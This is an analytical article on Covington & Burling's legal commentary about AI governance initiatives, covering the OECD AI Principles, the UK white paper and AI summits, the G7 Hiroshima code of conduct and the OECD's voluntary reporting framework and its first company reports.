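# Covington & Burling's commentary on UK and international AI governance initiatives

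## Covington's AI commentary and the OECD principles it starts from

Covington & Burling is an international law firm, founded in Washington, D.C., in 1919, that advises large technology companies and publishes free legal analysis on its blogs. Since 2019 the blogs have covered several government attempts to agree on how organisations should build and use AI: the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries; the UK government's white paper of 29 March 2023; the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park later that year; the code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies agreed under its "Hiroshima process"; and an AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The OECD Principles came first, and Covington's lawyers treat them as a shared source for much that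 followed.

A small group of the firm's technology lawyers writes most of the UK and international posts. Lisa Peets co-chairs the technology and communications regulation practice group and divides her time between London and Brussels. Marty Hansen has advised technology and life sciences companies on regulation, intellectual property and trade law for more than two decades. Dan Cooper co-chairs the data privacy and cybersecurity practice, and Mark Young is one of its vice-chairs. Marianna Drake and Sam Jungyun Choi advise on privacy law and AI regulation. They publish on three Covington blogs: Inside Global Tech; Inside Privacy, which concentrates on data protection; and Global Policy Watch, which covers legislation and public policy more broadly.

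### The client alert and the firm behind it

Most of these posts are what law firms call client alerts, short articles that explain a new rule or policy to clients and potential clients. Other large firms publish similar material. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) is headed "Client Alert", and White & Case keeps a running tracker of AI rules around the world.

Covington's post on the UK white paper, published on Inside Privacy, is typical of its commentary. Drake, Hansen, Peets and Young describe the government's definition of AI, its principles for regulators and its plans for central oversight. They then summarise the response of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and end with a "Next Steps" section that gives the closing date of the public consultation. Throughout, they compare the UK's approach with others,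 mostly the EU's, but do not say whether it is a good one.

Covington's commentary is restrained even for a law firm's. When EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, Gibson Dunn called it "a watershed moment for AI regulation". Covington's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Nearing the Finish Line*, published on Inside Privacy, set out what the negotiators "appear to have agreed upon" and warned that the text was not yet public. When the firm goes beyond summary, it tends to forecast. For instance, its *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) predicted that the incoming Trump administration would probably halt a planned rule on reporting and testing by AI developers, without saying whether it should.

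The white paper post closes by saying that the firm "regularly advises the world's top technology companies" on regulatory, compliance and public policy issues. *G7 Countries Publish Draft Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Development* (Drake, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) ends with nearly the same line but leaves out public policy. The mention of public policy matters because such work can include trying to influence legislation. The lawyers' biographies suggest that it does here. Peets's practice includes "legislative advocacy", Young offers advocacy on the reform of UK and EU technology law, and Cooper counsels clients on government affairs. Clients may therefore be paying the lawyers who explain rules in these posts to help change those rules.

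The posts seem to address companies, so they probably give more room to a company's questions (does this bind us, from when, how large is the fine) than to those of a trade union or someone refused a loan by an algorithm. The closing line doesn't show that a client paid for a particular post, approved it or shares its outlook, and it doesn't make the summaries wrong. The white paper post includes news that few clients would have welcomed. It reports the ICO's view that data protection law already requires companies to justify certain automated decisions, whereas the government had only asked regulators to consider requiring this. If the firm's position distorts the posts, it is more likely to do so through omission, which a comparison with the official texts can reveal.

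### Policy, promise and treaty

The initiatives that Covington covered differ considerably in the consequences of ignoring them. The UK white paper is domestic policy that creates no new law. In it, the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles within their own fields. A company that disregards the white paper may still break data protection or financial rules that a regulator now interprets with those principles in mind.

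The OECD Principles, the summit declarations and the Hiroshima code are voluntary international commitments, and the penalty for breaking them is political or reputational. The Principles are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to a note to that document, OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but the countries adhering to them are expected to "do their best to implement them". OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind every member that does not abstain.

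The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a treaty that binds the states and organisations that become Parties to it, normally by ratifying it. Signing alone is not usually enough. The duties fall on governments, which must implement them domestically.

Covington measures all of these against the EU AI Act, a binding law that applies directly to companies and entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It also requires checks and risk management for "high-risk" systems and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

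### What the OECD countries agreed

OECD ministers adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community had done the preparatory work in four meetings over the preceding autumn and winter. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

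There are ten items. Five state values, which in their 2019 form were:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other five are recommendations to governments: invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, adopt policies that help trustworthy systems reach the market, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The values apply more widely, because the OECD calls on everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including companies, to put them into practice. Some of the detail is fairly concrete. Under the transparency principle, for example, people harmed by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output. But phrases like "appropriate to the context" and "where feasible" appear throughout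 the text, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to comply.

Covington covered the OECD principles on the day they were adopted. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2019) is four paragraphs long and makes no argument. It accurately lists the five values and the five recommendations, then describes the follow-up work that ministers gave to an OECD committee, including regular progress reports starting five years on. It calls the countries "signatories" and describes recommendations "to be implemented" by them, but doesn't mention that the instrument is non-binding, which is the first thing a company's lawyer would want to know. It presents the values as something for countries to adhere to and omits the OECD's direct appeal to companies, although the accountability item does mention organisations that deploy or operate AI. It also omits the definition of an AI system, the part of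 the text that lawmakers later borrowed most directly.

### The definition and the 2024 update

The OECD revised that definition on 8 November 2023. The new version covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs capable of affecting its surroundings, physical or virtual. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. The OECD published the old and new wording along with its reasons for the change.

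| Element | 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | A language model picks up objectives from training that nobody wrote down |
| Input | not mentioned | the system "infers, from the input it receives" | Rules and data, from people or machines, determine what the system does |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | Removes doubt that generative AI falls within the definition |
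| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Change over time | levels of autonomy only | autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing while in use |

The definition depends mostly on the word "infers". OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary on the revision, applies the word both to building a model from data and to a finished system answering a prompt. The definition is deliberately broad, and also covers older, rule-based systems whose knowledge engineers entered by hand. Adaptiveness has the most awkward consequences for regulators. If a system keeps learning after its release, a safety check done at release may no longer hold, and somebody has to vouch for every later version under data that nobody has yet seen. The OECD offers automated testing during adaptation as a partial remedy. It leaves liability out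 of the definition and expects countries to narrow the term where a particular law requires it.

On 3 May 2024 the OECD adopted a broader revision, which it announced as a response to general-purpose and generative AI (OECD, 2024). People must now be able, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The text also covers misinformation, intentional and unintentional misuse, environmental sustainability and the need for national rules to work together. The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, under which it now asks organisations to work with their suppliers and users to manage risk at each phase of a system's life. The EU joined, bringing the number of adherents to 47. Covington does not appear to have written a separate post on either revision,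 so the link in its October 2023 post on the G7 draft leads to an account of the 2019 version.

In a report to its governing Council in April 2024, the OECD (2024) concluded that countries valued the original Principles and were implementing them, but some had told it that they struggled to turn such general statements into practical measures. Several added that the Principles would not contain the risks of AI without regulation. Some questions in the survey behind the report got few answers. Of the 46 countries then adhering to the Principles, 17 answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI and seven answered the one about its risks.

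On 19 February 2026, the OECD published its latest attempt to close the gap, a manual for companies, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The manual, which is also voluntary, sets out six steps, from writing responsible conduct into company policy to helping put right any harm, and gives practical examples for each.

### Did the later texts grow out of the Principles?

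In February 2025 Covington wrote that the OECD Principles had informed the Hiroshima code, the EU AI Act and the Framework Convention. "Informed" is vague, and it is more accurate for some of these texts than for others.

In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 governments say its list of actions is meant "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles". Drake and colleagues had already reported this about the draft. But the code asks developers to look for risks more specific than any in the OECD principles, such as models that help with biological weapons or copy themselves.

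The claim is true of the AI Act mainly for its definition of an AI system. In its 2024 report, the OECD says that this definition came from its own work and that its scheme for classifying AI systems featured in the EU institutions' work on the law. When it describes the Act, the OECD does not trace the bans or the duties for high-risk systems to the Principles. The EU also had its own source of values, because an expert group appointed by the European Commission had issued ethics guidelines in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted the Principles.

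The EU probably had some influence on the OECD's current definition of AI. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* quotes a draft that EU negotiators were using in March 2023, which already included the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD's own text still said "human-defined" and did not change until November, and the OECD gave alignment with the EU and Japan as one of its reasons for the revision. An OECD draft may have circulated earlier, however, so the dates do not settle who thought of the phrase. The two definitions still differ slightly. The Act's version, as it appears in Wiggin's *AI Act*, describes a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", while the OECD dropped "designed to operate" from its own.

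The OECD also has a stake in being seen as influential. It wrote that aligning the definitions would reinforce its "foundational position" in AI governance, and its claims of influence can go further than the evidence supports. In one passage of the 2024 report, it describes the UK white paper's principles as "based on" its own, and in another as merely reflecting them. Covington's lawyers wrote on Inside Privacy in 2023 only that the British principles "align with" the OECD's, which is the safer reading.

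The Framework Convention borrows openly from the OECD, but only to a limited extent. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the drafters took their definition from the OECD's November 2023 text so that countries would use the same terms. The definitions match nearly word for word, though outputs "may influence" an environment in the treaty, as quoted in the journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and "can influence" one in the OECD's version. The drafters also used OECD work for their examples of the stages in a system's life. The explanatory report lists the Principles as one of seven groups of texts that the negotiators took into account, together with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Hiroshima documents, the AI Act and several of the Council of Europe's own declarations. The negotiators were instructed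 to base the treaty on the Council of Europe's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

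## The UK's white paper and the AI summits

The UK adopted the OECD Principles in 2019, then took almost four years to decide how to apply similar principles at home. Covington's lawyers wrote about each stage: a national AI strategy in September 2021, a policy statement in July 2022 and the white paper in March 2023.

### From the strategy to the white paper

The strategy of 22 September 2021 was a ten-year plan, mostly about investment, skills, access to data and the spread of AI through the economy. Ministers wanted to regulate as little as possible and to rely on existing law in fields such as competition, data protection and financial services. They acknowledged that leaving each sector to its own regulator could produce overlaps and inconsistencies, and promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022.

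Covington's post on the strategy is more opinionated than its later UK posts. It appeared on Inside Privacy and has a section headed "Political analysis". Its listed contacts include Thomas Reilly, a former British ambassador who leads the firm's UK public policy work. The lawyers warned that if the UK moved away from EU rules, particularly on data, British AI companies might find it harder to operate in the EU. The EU might also become less willing to keep its "data adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow to the UK without extra safeguards. They expected the EU to pass its AI law before the UK published a proposal, in which case the UK might have to align with EU standards.

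The lawyers' forecast about timing was wrong. The UK published its white paper in March 2023, and the EU AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024. Their broader worry that the EU would set the standard has proved more accurate, because the UK has not followed the white paper with a law, and British companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the Act whatever Parliament does.

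The policy statement of July 2022 confirmed that the government saw no need for AI legislation yet. Regulators would apply a set of general principles, starting with guidance and voluntary measures, and would step in only against "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". Inside Privacy's post on the statement named some of the regulators involved, including the ICO, the competition authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the medicines regulator. It also noted that the government would consider updating these bodies' powers but did not think they all needed equal powers.

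The post mentions six principles but lists five. The list does not include accountability, which is in the white paper's later set. The lawyers also described the principles as "based on" the OECD's, whereas nine months later they made the weaker claim that the white paper's principles "align with" them.

### What Covington told clients about the white paper

The government picked out two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than trying to define AI in a single sentence. The April 2023 post on Inside Privacy explains the problem each one creates. An adaptive system infers patterns in data, often ones its programmers could not easily see or foresee, so it can be hard to explain why it produced a particular result. An autonomous system can carry out complex tasks and make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, so it can be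 hard to say who is responsible. A lending model that is trained on past loans and approves or refuses applicants by itself would have both problems.

Covington contrasted this approach with the EU's draft law, which used a general definition of AI. The contrast has since narrowed, because the final Act's definition refers to both autonomy and adaptiveness. However, the white paper uses "adaptiveness" differently from the OECD and EU texts, where it concerns systems that keep changing after their release. In the white paper's account, as Covington summarised it, a system that learned its patterns in training and never changed again would still count as adaptive.

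The white paper set out five principles for regulators to consider:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, including how a system works and when an organisation will use it
- fairness, which covers discrimination, legal rights and unfair commercial outcomes
- accountability and governance, with clarity about who answers for a system's output
- contestability and redress, meaning a clear route for people to dispute harmful outcomes or decisions

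The last of these gives complaints more prominence than the OECD does, since the OECD covers challenges to an AI system's output under transparency. But the list has no equivalent of the OECD's value of inclusive growth and sustainable development. Covington also found the British principles in line with a 2021 Council of Europe paper and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and consistent with many of the EU Act's objectives. This is true but not very informative, because it would be difficult to write principles this general that clashed with the others.

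The larger difference from the EU was that the UK government placed expectations on its existing regulators, while the EU's proposal placed duties on companies, with heavier duties for riskier systems. The UK government ruled out both a new AI law and a new AI regulator. Covington pointed out that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had already published a joint discussion paper on AI in October 2022, and that the ICO had updated its AI guidance in March 2023.

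The weakness of this arrangement is that regulators may disagree. A lender that scores applicants with AI could answer to the Financial Conduct Authority about lending rules, the ICO about personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission about discrimination, and each might interpret fairness differently. The government recognised the risk and proposed new central functions. Officials would assess how well the system was working, monitor AI risks across the country, educate the public and support testbeds and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The government would also continue to fund the AI Standards Hub, which leads British work on international technical standards. As Covington describes them, these functions include no power to overrule a regulator that interprets the principles differently from the others.

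Covington's summary is less definite about legislation than the white paper. Covington wrote that ministers "may later impose" a statutory duty to take the principles into account. The government had said that it anticipated the need to legislate for such a duty, according to a summary of a parliamentary report posted on Wired-Gov, a site that republishes official announcements. A company that read only the blog would have thought legislation less likely than ministers then did, though Covington's wording proved more accurate.

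### The ICO's objection

The ICO responded to the white paper on 11 April 2023. A large share of AI systems use personal data, so it expected much of the work of regulating AI to fall to it. It was happy to help the government fit the new principles to data protection law, but it saw a conflict over automated decisions. As Inside Privacy reported it, the argument went as follows:

1. The white paper dealt with automated decisions that have a legal or significant effect on a person. It told regulators to consider whether the operator of the system should have to give that person an appropriate justification.
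2. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection law, already governed some of these decisions. It applied where a system used personal data to make a decision of this kind without human involvement, as when software refuses a loan and nobody reviews the refusal.
3. In the ICO's view, an operator had to provide a justification whenever Article 22 applied. A regulator had nothing left to consider.
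4. The same refusal could therefore fall under two standards, and a company that relied on the white paper might treat as optional something that the law demanded. The ICO asked the government to clarify the point.

The objection was narrow because Article 22 did not cover decisions in which a person played a meaningful part, or systems that used no personal data. In those cases the white paper's "consider" could remain. The ICO's reading also went a little beyond the article's wording, which guaranteed human intervention and a chance to comment on and contest the decision. The article did not mention a justification, though it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

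Parliament has since replaced Article 22. At the start of 2025, JD Supra's *AI regulation in 2025* noted that the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then before Parliament, would relax the rules on automated decisions. The bill became law that June. The old article allowed fully automated decisions with significant effects only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The new Articles 22A to 22D remove that restriction for most decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still give people information about such decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention. Companies can therefore automate more decisions than in 2023, but the ICO's basic point still holds because these safeguards are compulsory. It is less clear whether the "information" must include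 a justification for the decision.

### What became of the next steps

According to Covington's April 2023 post, the consultation would close on 21 June, and the government would then respond and publish an "AI Regulation Roadmap". Regulators would issue guidance within a year, and the statutory duty might follow later.

On 31 August 2023, the House of Commons science and technology committee published an interim report on the government's plans. It welcomed the white paper as a first effort but asked for a "tightly-focused AI Bill" in the next parliamentary session and a study of whether regulators had the money and powers to do the job. Covington's lawyers summarised the report accurately in Inside Global Tech's *UK Parliament Publishes Interim Report on the UK's AI Governance Proposals* (2023), but left out why the committee wanted a bill so soon. According to Wired-Gov, the committee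 expected a general election in 2024 and feared that a later bill would come too late.

The post also listed only five of the committee's twelve "challenges" of AI governance: bias, privacy, intellectual property, liability and international coordination. Most of these are familiar legal problems for a technology company. The seven it left out include the possibility that AI could threaten human life, which the committee wanted governance to address with national security protections.

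The government responded to the consultation on 6 February 2024, more than seven months after it closed. According to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, ministers offered £10 million to help regulators build their skills, as part of a package of over £100 million that also funded research. They asked key regulators to publish, by the end of April, their plans for responding to AI. That deadline, which was only for plans, fell thirteen months after the white paper, whereas Covington's timetable had regulators issuing guidance within twelve months. Some regulators were further along. Inside Global Tech reported at the time that the ICO had begun consulting on generative AI in January 2024, starting with whether developers may lawfully scrape personal data from the web to train models.

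In the response, ministers also now argued that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems might eventually need targeted, binding requirements. The white paper had left regulators to deal with AI according to how people used it in each sector. Such requirements would instead apply to the developer, before anyone had decided what the model was for.

Labour took up this idea in its 2024 election manifesto, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won the election on 4 July, and many observers expected a bill in the King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, two weeks later. But the King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Euronews (2024) reported, and no bill followed.

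The government has still not kept its promise. In *UK AI regulation*, published on 1 June 2026, the law firm RPC says that the government has "blown hot and cold" and has not released even a draft bill. RPC had expected a bill in late 2024 that would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. It says the delay is "apparently" due to the government's wish to stay in step with the United States.

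The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, notes that the government instead spread digital policy across bills on cybersecurity, health data, policing, digital identity and other subjects. The Regulating for Growth Bill probably has the most direct bearing on AI regulation. According to Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, the plans would let government departments revise or repeal rules they consider outdated or burdensome, and regulators would make more use of sandboxes. Lawyers and technology executives broadly welcomed the bill, although one lawyer doubted it would do much for small firms struggling with energy and employment costs.

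The government has kept developing sandboxes, which were among the white paper's central functions in 2023. In October 2025 it asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", an economy-wide sandbox, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It has made less progress on the statutory duty, which would have made regulators take AI principles into account when using their powers. The 2026 bill instead mainly provides a way to remove or loosen rules.

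### The summits

The UK's domestic plans stalled, but it had more success in starting an international process. It convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the same week that the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code. Three more summits have followed.

In its October 2023 post on the parliamentary report, Covington told readers to expect further British policy after the Bletchley summit. The firm's quarterly technology update on Inside Global Tech for the end of 2023 is a round-up of American developments and does not cover the summit, but it does mention guidelines on secure AI development that British and American cybersecurity agencies issued jointly. A monthly post on the Trump administration's AI policy mentions the 2025 Paris summit.

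At Bletchley, the attending countries agreed a declaration that recognised AI's opportunities and risks and called for joint work on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it a "landmark agreement". The more practical result was the UK's AI Safety Institute. Jones's *Key Takeaways from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the government set up the institute to test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

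The participants planned to meet every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The second summit kept to that schedule and took place in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, made voluntary safety commitments. The UK government announced that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The companies also promised to be open about their approach to frontier safety. Separately, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the level of capability at which a model could pose severe risks, the law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

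France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a move away from safety towards investment, adoption and access to AI. China signed the joint declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the UK and the United States refused (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

Covington's account of the Paris AI summit is mostly about the American vice president, JD Vance. Inside Global Tech (2025) set out the four priorities in Vance's speech, among them "pro-growth" policies in place of "excessive regulation", and quoted a warning against "handwringing about safety". It then says that the US and the UK refused to sign the summit agreement after the speech. The post gives no reason for the British decision, so a reader could assume that the UK shared Vance's objections. ITPro's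 *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports different reasons. The British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. Lawyers who mainly advise American government contractors wrote the Covington post, and their subject was US policy, which may explain why it mentions the UK only briefly.

Both countries endorsed the next summit's declaration a year later. Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South. The declaration calls for cheaper AI systems and wider access to them, and has no binding provisions. The CyberWire counted about 88 countries and regional organisations that endorsed it, including the UK, the US and Russia. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar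 (2026), later gave a total of 91.

The CyberWire suggests that the US and the UK did not sign the Paris text because it focused more on safety than on adoption. That does not fit the UK's explanation very well, since the UK complained partly that the text left out security. For the US, the form of the agreement may have mattered as much as the subject. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation on AI while still opposing formal global governance.

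## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 13 October it released eleven draft principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and the European Commission opened a survey on them that closed a week later. Covington published its post on the draft on 26 October, after the survey had closed. The G7 agreed the final code on 30 October.

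Drake and colleagues gave each principle a sentence or two. They correctly wrote that the code would be voluntary and would complement the binding EU AI Act. They also wrote that the principles would apply to everyone in the AI value chain, from designers to users. That was true of the draft, but the G7 addressed the final code to organisations developing the most advanced systems. According to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a separate list of twelve principles, the last of which concerns responsible use, covers all AI actors.

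### From the draft to the final code

The first two principles in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* cover testing and vulnerabilities. Developers should test a system throughout its life, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. After release, they should watch for misuse and make it easy for users and third parties to report problems. The final code adds a list of dangers to test for "as appropriate", including biological weapons, self-copying models, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure and failures that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. It also suggests paying people who find flaws.

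Three more principles cover public reporting and information sharing. Developers should publish the capabilities and limits of each significant new release, disclose their risk management policies, and share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers. Under the final code, public reports should include details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, and information sharing should protect intellectual property.

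The sixth principle covers security, especially of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The draft said only that security controls "may include" securing the weights. The final version says developers should keep them in a secure environment with limited access and have a programme for detecting insider threats.

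The G7 did, however, loosen the draft's provisions on marking AI-generated content. The draft called for watermarks or similar signals that identify the model behind a piece of content, but the final code asks for them only "where technically feasible". The draft also said that this data should leave out information about the user, whereas the final code says the data "need not include" such information.

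The research principles changed less. Under these principles, developers should prioritise work on safety and on problems such as climate change and health, and help write international technical standards.

The principle on data became much weaker. In the draft, organisations were to commit to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material, audit their data inputs and support appropriate transparency about training datasets. In the final version, the G7 dropped the word "audits", only encouraged the safeguards and made transparency one of several measures that "could" be appropriate. The code therefore offers less than the draft did to authors and publishers who want to know whether a developer trained on their work.

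The G7 also softened a passage on AI systems that organisations should not develop or deploy. The draft ruled out systems that violate human rights, undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism, among other things. The final code instead says organisations should not develop or deploy systems "in ways that" have such effects. It no longer lists human rights violations separately, but it still covers substantial risks to human rights.

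Covington's post left out that passage. It also mentioned testing but not the use of independent outsiders, information sharing but not incident reporting, and data safeguards but not transparency about training datasets. These omissions are reasonable in a short summary, but each removes something that would let people outside a company see what it is doing. The post did include public transparency reports and third-party discovery of flaws.

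Covington's commentary omitted the G7 governments' own commitment to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable for following the principles. The commitment was in the draft and remained in the final code, and of the commentary's omissions, it mattered most later. A company deciding whether to endorse the code would have wanted to know that it might later be asked what it had done.

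### The questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations that chose to follow the code were applying it. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. They included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

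Covington covered the launch twelve days later in *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a post on Inside Global Tech. The post goes through the seven parts of the questionnaire, which has 39 questions.

| Part | Questions | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How does the organisation test whether a system is fit to leave development? |
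| Risk management and information security | 8 | How does it protect model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Does it say where its training data came from? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do staff receive training on its risk policies? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Can users identify AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What is it doing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
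| Human and global interests | 4 | Does it support digital literacy? |

The deadline for the first reports was 15 April 2025. Covington wrote that the OECD would publish them and was inviting organisations to update them annually. The rules on the OECD's website are stricter: they require a new report at least every twelve months and allow the OECD to delist an organisation that misses this deadline.

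Covington made clear that the OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, checks only that a report answers every question, that its links work and that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible country. The Secretariat does not assess whether the answers are true. The reporting organisation declares that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire are listed on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The questionnaire has no pass mark, so a company that reports having no watermarking and no insider threat programme can be listed alongside one that has both.

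The OECD can also delist an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report. Covington's post doesn't mention delisting, the closest thing the framework has to a penalty. The Secretariat would probably have to learn of a false answer from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

### The first reports

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, although some sources give the figure as 20. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* says 19 in its text, and the list below has 20 entries because the Japanese company Rakuten appears twice. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also says 19. The OECD's later analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covers 20 submissions. It may include a report that arrived after April, or it may count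 Rakuten twice. The OECD's website now says that the analysis covered 25.

Thirteen companies had pledged at the launch to complete the questionnaire, and all but Amazon did so in the first round. Amazon and four other organisations had followed by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The 24 organisations that had reported by then included Google, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. Nine were Japanese and seven American, but none was based in the UK, France or Italy, which are all G7 members. Meta had not reported either.

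Covington expected the first reports to show how companies manage AI risks, and they do so in outline. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the analysis, describes widespread red-teaming and finds that some developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tend to look more at risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, which outsiders seldom see. Few organisations beyond some large firms use watermarking or similar tools, although the code devotes one of its eleven actions to them.

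In announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the analysis is based on what companies wrote about themselves.

A complete report can contain little information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed ten pages, the fewest of any large organisation. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly the "Transparency Hub" on the company's website. One question about security has five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic answers all five with a single sentence naming sections of the hub.

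The other six answers contain some information. For example, new Anthropic staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from its most capable models. Anthropic has also signed an agreement to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The hub may contain good answers to the remaining questions, and a company has good reason to maintain one detailed page instead of several. But Anthropic can change that page at any time, so a reader in 2026 can't easily tell from the report what the company was doing in April 2025. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed on the same day, is 34 pages long and gives more of its answers directly, though its answer about classifying risks begins with a general view of how developers of business software should assess them.

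Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the 24 reports. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. The questions contributed to these problems, because many asked only whether an organisation did something. Thirteen reports described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information on particular models, and one focused on models. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

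Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The study is still fairly critical of how large developers answered, observing that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and rely on documents they manage themselves.

### Version 2.0

The framework had 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026, only one more than in late November, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. Small firms had struggled with questions about model training and research budgets that had little to do with their work. Some larger organisations had also stayed away. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework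 had filed a report.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which is shorter and has a better interface, on 28 May 2026. It is meant for small and medium-sized firms and for companies that deploy AI as well as those that build it. The OECD said that more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it, and planned to use reports received by 1 September in its next review. In its announcement, the OECD promised "comparable information", as it had in 2025, but mentioned no new check on whether the answers are true.

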